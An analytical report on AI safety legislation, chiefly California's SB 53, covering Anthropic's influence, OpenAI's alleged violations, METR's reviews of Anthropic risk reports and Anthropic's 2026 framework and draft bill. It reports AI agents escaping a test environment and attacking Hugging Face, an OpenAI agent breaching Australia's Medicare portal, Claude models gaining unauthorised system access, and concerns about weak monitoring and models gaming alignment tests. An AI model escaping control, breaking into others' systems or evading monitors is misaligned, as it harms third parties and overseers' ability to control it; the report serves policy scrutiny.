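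The timing also doesn't support a strong claim of influence. Wiener could hardly have drafted the 8 July amendments in response to a proposal published the day before, and in March he had already announced his plan to follow the Working Group. If Anthropic influenced the amendments, it did so privately, before publishing its proposal.

Anthropic had already pointed out, in its March response to the Working Group's draft report, that no law required frontier companies to have a safety policy ("even one entirely of their choice"), publish it, or document their tests. These later became SB 53's main requirements for large developers. Anthropic may have influenced the final report, since the Working Group took comments on its draft, but the draft already emphasised transparency and Anthropic largely agreed with it.

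The best evidence of direct influence is in the Assembly committee's July analysis, which described the newly introduced $100 million revenue threshold as "a threshold recently referenced by Anthropic" and cited the company's 7 July post in a footnote. The committee had therefore read the proposal and used it to support an amendment, but its stated reasons for the change were the Working Group's doubts about relying on computing power alone and a wish to spare start-ups. Amodei later said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption, which is consistent with the committee's account. The final law kept the revenue test but raised the threshold to $500 million.

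For everything else, the people who worked on the bill credited other sources. The committee wrote that SB 53's scope drew on SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the Working Group report. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, matched the bill's main provisions to particular passages in the report. Wiener's office said the report heavily influenced the July amendments, according to *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*. These statements are not quite neutral, because Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his last bill. He therefore had good reason to stress the influence of the governor's own experts and little reason to mention an AI company.

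Anthropic's public support came too late to shape the bill's text, but it may have helped the bill become law. KQED suggested that it might help persuade Newsom. The final Senate vote was not close, so an endorsement could have mattered most to the governor's decision. Newsom also had other reasons to sign. The bill carried out much of his Working Group's advice, and Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation" in a statement published by Governor Newsom's office (2025).

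WIRED later credited Anthropic's support with "securing" the transparency requirements in California, but did not explain how. Lobbying records would help only a little, because California requires companies that employ lobbyists to disclose which bills they worked on and what they spent, but not which clauses they asked for. On the public evidence, Anthropic probably contributed the idea of a revenue threshold and helped more generally by showing that a company could publish a safety plan and still compete. The rest is much more likely to have come from the Working Group.

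Cuéllar, one of the Working Group's three leaders, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of the company's board, in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). On 4 August 2026 the company named him its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). His appointment is not evidence that Anthropic influenced the group's final report, since he joined the Trust seven months after the report came out and had shared the group's leadership with two others. Critics who suspect that Anthropic is too close to its regulators may still find it telling.

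### Anthropic's compliance plan and New York's law

Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, its plan under SB 53, in December 2025. According to Anthropic, the framework covers CBRN threats, offensive cyber operations, sabotage by AI models and loss of control. It also describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, separate from the new one it designated as its "frontier AI framework" under SB 53. The law penalises large developers for breaking their frameworks. If Anthropic promises something only in the Responsible Scaling Policy and then fails to do it, it has probably not broken the law, although it could still be liable for misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. Any developer can divide its promises this way, putting modest ones in the plan that the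 state enforces and more ambitious ones elsewhere.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to write safety protocols and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. Unlike SB 53, it required independent audits but not a separate report for each model. WIRED reports that Anthropic also supported the New York law. The legislature passed the bill before Anthropic published its outline, which is another sign that the main ideas in SB 53 were already circulating.

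## Is publishing safety plans and test results enough?

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that "transparency alone is not sufficient" and proposed outside evaluation and ways to block dangerous models. Critics of disclosure laws object that developers write their own rules, nobody outside checks the results, and nobody can stop a dangerous release. Events since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 mostly support these objections, although companies have also published alarming facts that outsiders could hardly have discovered for themselves.

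### The case that disclosure is too weak

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, as saying of companies that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company then only has to follow the rules it chose. Anthropic warned of this problem in 2024, when it said that companies could declare very weak practices. Linden, the invented company whose safety plan was poor but honest, would comply with SB 53 much as it would with Anthropic's outline.

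Companies can also loosen their rules later. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), lists two examples from Anthropic itself, given by Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's separate plan for SB 53 has, according to Calvin, no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. That is a good argument for replacing an outdated test, but a weaker one for dropping a promise to stop, since a company can keep that promise while changing every test it uses.

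Amodei conceded the point about outside checks in a September 2026 essay, noting that Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, cites the sentence as proof that a long report need not be complete. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race that Amodei says makes the risks worse.

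SB 53 also doesn't let anyone block a model's release. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "critical" for cyber risk under its own Preparedness Framework, meaning the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. The release may have been safe if OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, but SB 53 gave California no power to judge whether they were.

### The reply: disclosure produces evidence

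Anthropic presented its 2025 proposal as an interim step that would give lawmakers evidence while people worked out proper standards. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra has since argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that standards depend on such evidence. She writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. She worries that talk of "auditing" is premature when companies don't make claims precise enough for an auditor to check.

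Her argument supports Anthropic's 2025 view that it was too early to write pass marks into law. It also suggests that researchers need much more than the summaries the 2025 outline would have required.

Anthropic's own risk reports show what fuller disclosure can achieve. The second, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a security blog, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for misuse. The gap led Anthropic to revise its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because Anthropic revealed a lot that it did not have to. He adds that this holds only if the company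 is not silently leaving out the worst.

However, these reports are voluntary. Neither the 2025 outline nor SB 53 requires anything so detailed, and developers submit the summaries of internal risks that SB 53 does require to the state in confidence. The best evidence for disclosure therefore comes from a company disclosing more than such a law would require.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had published its plan under the law, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May. As Forlini explains, OpenAI said in the plan that it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would give the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tier would determine the safeguards.

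OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them. It did publish results under the older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53, and said the newer framework explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements.

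The complaint looks strong for loss of control, where there was apparently no substitute assessment. For cyber risk, OpenAI could argue that it did the work and reported it under another name. Either way, disclosure partly worked, because a small nonprofit found a discrepancy just by comparing two sets of public documents.

However, three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, far less than training a frontier model. OpenAI also chose the tiers itself. If it had promised less in May, the Midas Project would have had less to complain about, so a cautious lawyer may advise OpenAI to promise less when it next revises the plan.

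### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The suit concerns AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

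The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law allows claims based on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still matter in court, but the state is evidently not relying mainly on SB 53's fines. Four nonprofits also used the unfair competition law that month in a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

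Bonta's office also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI may dispute these allegations. If they are true, neither SB 53's reporting system nor the subpoenas had given the state a full account of the incidents.

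### What METR saw that the public did not

METR has been able to compare what Anthropic publishes with what it withholds. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the internal version of the August report for METR. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

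Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a serious problem for a law based on disclosure. A company may have good reason to withhold details that could help someone evade its monitoring, but readers can't tell whether the missing text would make the company look better or worse.

The review had its own limits. METR worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, though it made no redactions. METR had more access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could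 help other developers move faster.

In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes a difference between the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was probably true, and a prosecutor would struggle to call it materially misleading, but it conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

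Preparing for outside evaluators can itself expose mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, then found nothing else of similar severity.

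### Would SB 53 have covered the Medicare breach?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The nonprofits' suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists the breach among several cases of AI agents acting without human control.

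SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents." These include harm from a catastrophic risk, any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, certain thefts of model weights, and certain deceptions by a model.

The Medicare breach probably doesn't qualify, because breaking into someone else's system isn't enough by itself. OpenAI seems to have lost control of the agent, but there is no report that anyone was hurt, and the breach's minor effects fall far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. An agent that hid its activity from OpenAI's monitors might meet the remaining clause, on deception, if the episode also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

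Even if the breach had qualified for reporting, Australia might still have waited to hear about it. The 15-day limit starts when the developer discovers an incident, so slow detection delays the report. The report would go confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 does not require anyone to notify the victim. Anthropic's 2025 outline would not have required a report.

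### Anthropic's June 2026 framework

Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June 2026, alongside Amodei's essay on AI policy. Amodei's main example of the danger was Claude Mythos Preview, which by then had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

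Much of the 2025 outline remains. Large developers would still write, publish and follow their own safety plans, name a responsible officer, and publish system cards. Lying about compliance would still be illegal. Developers would submit a certificate to a government agency every year instead of publishing one before each release, and they would no longer have 30 days to correct violations.

Anthropic also narrowed the list of weapons. Instead of all CBRN threats, the 2026 testing and reporting duties concentrate on biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated AI research. The main additions are:

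- **Risk reports.** At least every six months, a developer would assess the risk from its models as a whole, including any substantially riskier ones it uses only internally. Someone reading the public version should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information.
- **Independent evaluators.** Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start engaging at least one evaluator with no financial interest in it. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, test the most capable models, and publish a review that also judges the redactions.
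- **Incident reports.** Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the agency. Theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt.
- **Penalties and whistleblowing.** Fines would grow with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue. Retaliation against people who report in good faith would be illegal.
- **Options for blocking models.** An agency could seek fines, stop a developer from deploying further models, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use.
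- **Conditions on preemption.** Congress should override state laws only if it passes a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and then only for the specific functions that the federal law covers.

Several of these address the problems that appeared later in the year. An evaluator who thought Linden's filter was useless could say so publicly. If the evaluator found that Linden's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite the filter, the agency could act, even though Linden had followed its plan perfectly. Anthropic's own August report would get a mixed grade under the company's standard for risk reports, because METR reached the same overall conclusion from the internal version but formed a lower opinion of the monitoring.

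The Medicare breach would still not have to be reported, because Anthropic's definition also counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. To cover such cases, a law would have to require developers to report a model's unauthorised access to other people's systems even if it injures no one.

The plan depends heavily on evaluators, and Anthropic admits that a mature evaluation industry doesn't yet exist. It also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire the least demanding evaluator. Its proposed remedies include government ratings, random assignment of highly rated evaluators, and pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on one client. Anthropic presents these remedies and the powers to block models as options rather than firm requirements. It suggests that lawmakers could start with a lighter version and revisit that choice as models and evaluators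 improve.

### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the June framework into legislative language. But it gave the government much less power than some of the options in the framework.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of deaths, injuries or damage above SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. If tests showed that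 a model could teach a novice to make a pathogen, but nobody was known to be trying, a court might well decide that the risk was not imminent and refuse to act.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluation and override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that Anthropic's draft set no licensing requirements or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Calvin objected that the draft would require a court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on the market. He thought the draft might make it harder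 to restrict a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

The draft also barred the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden, only Congress could have tightened the rules. Anthropic had argued since 2024 that AI moves too fast for rigid laws, so this was an odd position for it to take.

Hashim thought the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures of containment and the risks of automated research. Mowshowitz also found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but was not convinced that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. The FRONTIER Act had a troubled history too. LawAI had opposed an earlier bill by Obernolte and Trahan because it wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

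Anthropic had a reason to want courts involved. It was fighting the Pentagon over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk, and a government that can block models for safety could also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement across the industry. The June framework had offered protections against such abuse, including expedited appeals and a rule that the agency treat all developers alike, and it did not require the risk to be imminent.

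Cimino said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough," that Anthropic would revise it, and that the draft left out some things the company ultimately wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that circulating a bill shows Congress what its sponsor would accept. Amodei answered Calvin later in October and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. He also wrote that the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. Anthropic's public requests in September 2025 partly support this claim, but its outline two months earlier was weaker on incident reports and whistleblowers than the final law.

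In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies with employee-like access, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for frontier development generally. He also described first steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily.
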